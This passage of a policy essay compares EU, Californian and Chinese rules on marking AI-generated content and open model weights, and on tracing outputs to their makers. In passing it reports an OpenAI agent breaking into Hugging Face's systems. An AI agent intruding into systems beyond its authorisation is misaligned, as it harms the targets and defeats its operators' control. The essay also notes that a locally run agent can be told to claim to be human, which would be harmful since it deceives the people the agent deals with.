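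The guidelines exempt source code because a computer executes it. Article 50(2) is meant to stop people from being deceived by what they see, read or hear, so the Commission excludes content that nobody is meant to interpret or act on. The exemption also covers comments that form an integral part of the code, even though comments are the easiest part to watermark.

A fully compliant service can therefore write malware for a user without marking it. An AI agent's web requests and browser actions are exempt for the same reason. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems would not have had to mark its attack traffic, even if the rule had been in force.

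AI translation is exempt too, because the Commission treats it as standard editing. A fraudster could write an appeal for money and have a hosted service translate it into ten languages, and the service would not have to mark the translations.

Article 50(1) comes closer to identifying somebody. It requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and the guidelines interpret this to mean that an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A shopkeeper could then learn who sent an agent to place an order, but an offender who runs an agent locally can instruct it to claim to be human.

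By contrast, the Commission says the duty to mark content focuses on how the content was made, "not on who created the content", and companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A provider that gave each customer a separate watermark key would need another legal basis for doing so.

### California's rules for licensors and hosting sites

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, has a similar purpose. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the state's plan as labelling AI content "fake" and much real content "real", and displaying both labels online. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties that begin in 2027 and 2028.

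The Act covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but not in text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). As far as is technically feasible, the mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", in the words of a bill summary published by CalMatters.

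Under the Act as passed, the mark must also convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. This is more than the EU requires, and an investigator could use the time and identifier to request the matching log entry from the provider. But the Act does not require providers to keep such a log. Their public detectors report "system provenance data", which the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* defines as data that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user.

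The *California AI Transparency Act* defines a generative AI system as AI that can generate synthetic content, which seems to include a model by itself. The EU, by contrast, separates models from systems. How to count the users of a downloadable model is less clear. A developer can count downloads, but one person may download a model many times or share a single download with a thousand people.

The law affects open weights most through its licensing rules. A covered provider that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the system's ability to add the hidden mark. If the provider discovers that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours or risk a penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026).

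This suits a company with fifty business customers. A developer who has published weights usually doesn't know who altered them, and some common open-source licences are irrevocable. Even a valid revocation would leave the file on the licensee's computer.

AB 853 puts the other duty on websites. From 1 January 2027, a site that lets Californians download model weights or source code must not knowingly provide a system that fails to add the required marks (Mayer Brown, 2025). The duty applies whether or not the site charges for downloads. This is the only rule in the three jurisdictions aimed directly at distributing weights.

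The rule's effect depends on how "knowingly" and "required" are interpreted. If "knowingly" requires proof that the site had tested a particular model or received a complaint, a site that tests nothing may be safe. If "required" covers only systems with more than a million users, the rule will not cover most of the altered versions that volunteers upload. On a broader reading, a site might have to remove nearly every image generator it hosts, since few have marks in their weights. Text-only models should be unaffected on either reading.

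The law may also change before anyone tests these questions. When it took effect, legislators were already considering amendments that would rewrite several of its requirements, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

### China's labels and logs

In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which go further towards identifying people. The Measures require visible labels on content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. A hidden label must include the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

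Social media platforms must check uploaded files for this metadata. If they find it, they label the post as AI-generated. If they find none, they label the post as possibly AI-generated when the user declares that AI made it, or as suspected AI-generated when they detect other traces of AI. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or forge the labels, or supply tools for doing so.

A service may provide content without a visible label if the user asks for it and the service's terms make the user responsible for labelling. The service must then keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card.

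Together, these rules can let Chinese police trace a file to a provider, then to an account through the provider's records, and then to a registered name. But they apply to services offered to the public in China, and publishing weights abroad does not by itself count as offering one. Someone in China who runs a model locally must declare AI content when posting it on a platform, but compliance depends on that person's honesty.

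The table compares what the three sets of rules contribute to a trace when the output comes from a hosted service.

| Link in the trace | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mark on the output | Yes, except code, very short text and some other outputs | Images, video and audio | Yes, in metadata |
| The mark survives | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible | Law forbids removal, watermark optional |
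| Someone can read it | Free detectors, with full access for police | Free detectors | Platforms must check |
| A record ties it to a source | Usually the company, account logs optional | Company, time and identifier, no duty to keep logs | Provider code and content number, some logs for six months |
| Evidence ties the source to a person | No | No | Verified identity of the account holder |

The EU and California rules are mainly meant to tell people that content is synthetic. China's rules are also meant to identify the person responsible. The drawback is that the government can then find out who made a satirical image as well as a fraudulent one.

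### One model from China to a laptop in Europe

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of an image generator on an American hosting site, and a volunteer uploads a compressed version. A man in Germany downloads that version and runs it on his laptop with a free program. He uses it to make a picture of a flooded house for a fake charity appeal.

The Chinese developer must label the output of its public app in China. If it offers the app in the EU, it must mark the output there too, because Article 50 of the AI Act applies to foreign providers. For the weights themselves, the EU encourages but does not require a built-in mark. California would require one if the developer counts as a covered provider.

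The hosting site has no marking duty under Article 50, which applies only to providers and professional users of AI systems. From January, California's rule could force the site to remove the model if it knows that the required marks are missing. The rule protects Californians, so the site could block downloads in California and keep offering the model in Germany, though a single worldwide policy might be easier.

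The volunteer has uploaded another component, so the EU requires nothing more. The same is true for the programmer who wrote the free program, if it comes without a model. A finished app that combined the two would be a system and would have to mark its pictures.

**The user** has assembled a working image generator from two components, and neither component's maker had to mark anything. The EU exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from labelling deepfakes, even those they post on social media. A fraudster who regularly makes money this way would not qualify, so he may well be required to label his fake photograph visibly, but he will not do it.

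No one in this chain had a firm duty under EU law to supply even the first link needed to trace the picture. If the man had used the same model through a European company's website, that company would have had to sign and watermark the picture, and police could have asked it for any logs it had kept.

### "Technically feasible" compared with "viable"

Lawmakers who require an unproven technology have to decide what happens if it doesn't work. American states with microstamping laws required no one to comply until the state had officially found the technology viable.

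The EU set a fixed start date for the marking duty in Article 50 and made the required quality of the marks depend on what is feasible. A manufacturer could delay microstamping by refusing to make a pistol for the state to assess, but an AI provider can't postpone Article 50 this way, because the regulator can ask at any time why its marks are weaker than its competitors'. The Commission treats feasibility as objective and expects companies to keep up as methods improve, so a company can't cite a lack of money or skill as an excuse if a method is available to others.

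The EU's test is also broader because the Code requires companies to test their marks against deliberate removal as well as ordinary editing, whereas California did not have to consider how easily an owner could remove a microstamp. But the Code sets no threshold for the "low error rates" it requires, so OpenAI's text watermark might pass despite the passages it misses.

Under both approaches, an industry can benefit from not developing a technology. The guidelines do not require providers to use methods that are still experimental or not yet on the market, and text watermarks embedded in a model's weights would probably be exempt today on those grounds. As long as no major developer adopts them, each can truthfully say that they are not established practice. But if a leading company successfully released a model with such a watermark, it would undermine that defence for the others, much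 as the first microstamped pistol would have done for gun makers.

### Should developers have to mark open weights?

The best argument for requiring developers to mark their models is that they only have to do it once for all users. If the mark is in the weights, every unaltered copy and most compressed copies produce marked outputs, and users don't need to install anything or even know about the mark. Nobody further down the chain can do this as cheaply. Small companies that build on the weights also wouldn't have to invent their own marks.

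Encouraging developers to adopt these methods voluntarily has achieved little so far, judging by the developers' reports that Casper and colleagues examined. A legal duty would at least make developers test the methods on large models, which researchers have rarely been able to do.

Ordinary fine-tuning removes much of a text watermark, and the developer can't prevent it. A law requiring watermarks to survive after release would therefore punish developers for other people's changes. Requiring a watermark only at release would be fair to developers, but would do little against an offender who fine-tunes the model or downloads a version someone else has altered.

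A marking requirement would also be hard to combine with open development, because methods such as OpenStamp depend on keeping the original weights secret. Developers outside the jurisdiction could ignore the rule and release unmarked models. Some users, including people who want to avoid being traced, would prefer those models, particularly if marking harmed quality.

The case for requiring a mark is stronger for image generators than for text models. People who adapt an image generator often leave its decoder unchanged, so a mark built into the decoder is more likely to survive. A requirement limited to images would help platforms recognise pictures that careless users make with local models. It might also show police which model an offender used, but they would still have to find the offender by other means.

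Regulators can put pressure on hosting sites more easily than on developers, because a few large sites handle most downloads and have legal departments that respond to regulators. In 2027, California's pressure on these sites could persuade developers to add marks. It could instead push unmarked models onto smaller sites and file-sharing networks, where investigators would not have the download records that large sites keep.
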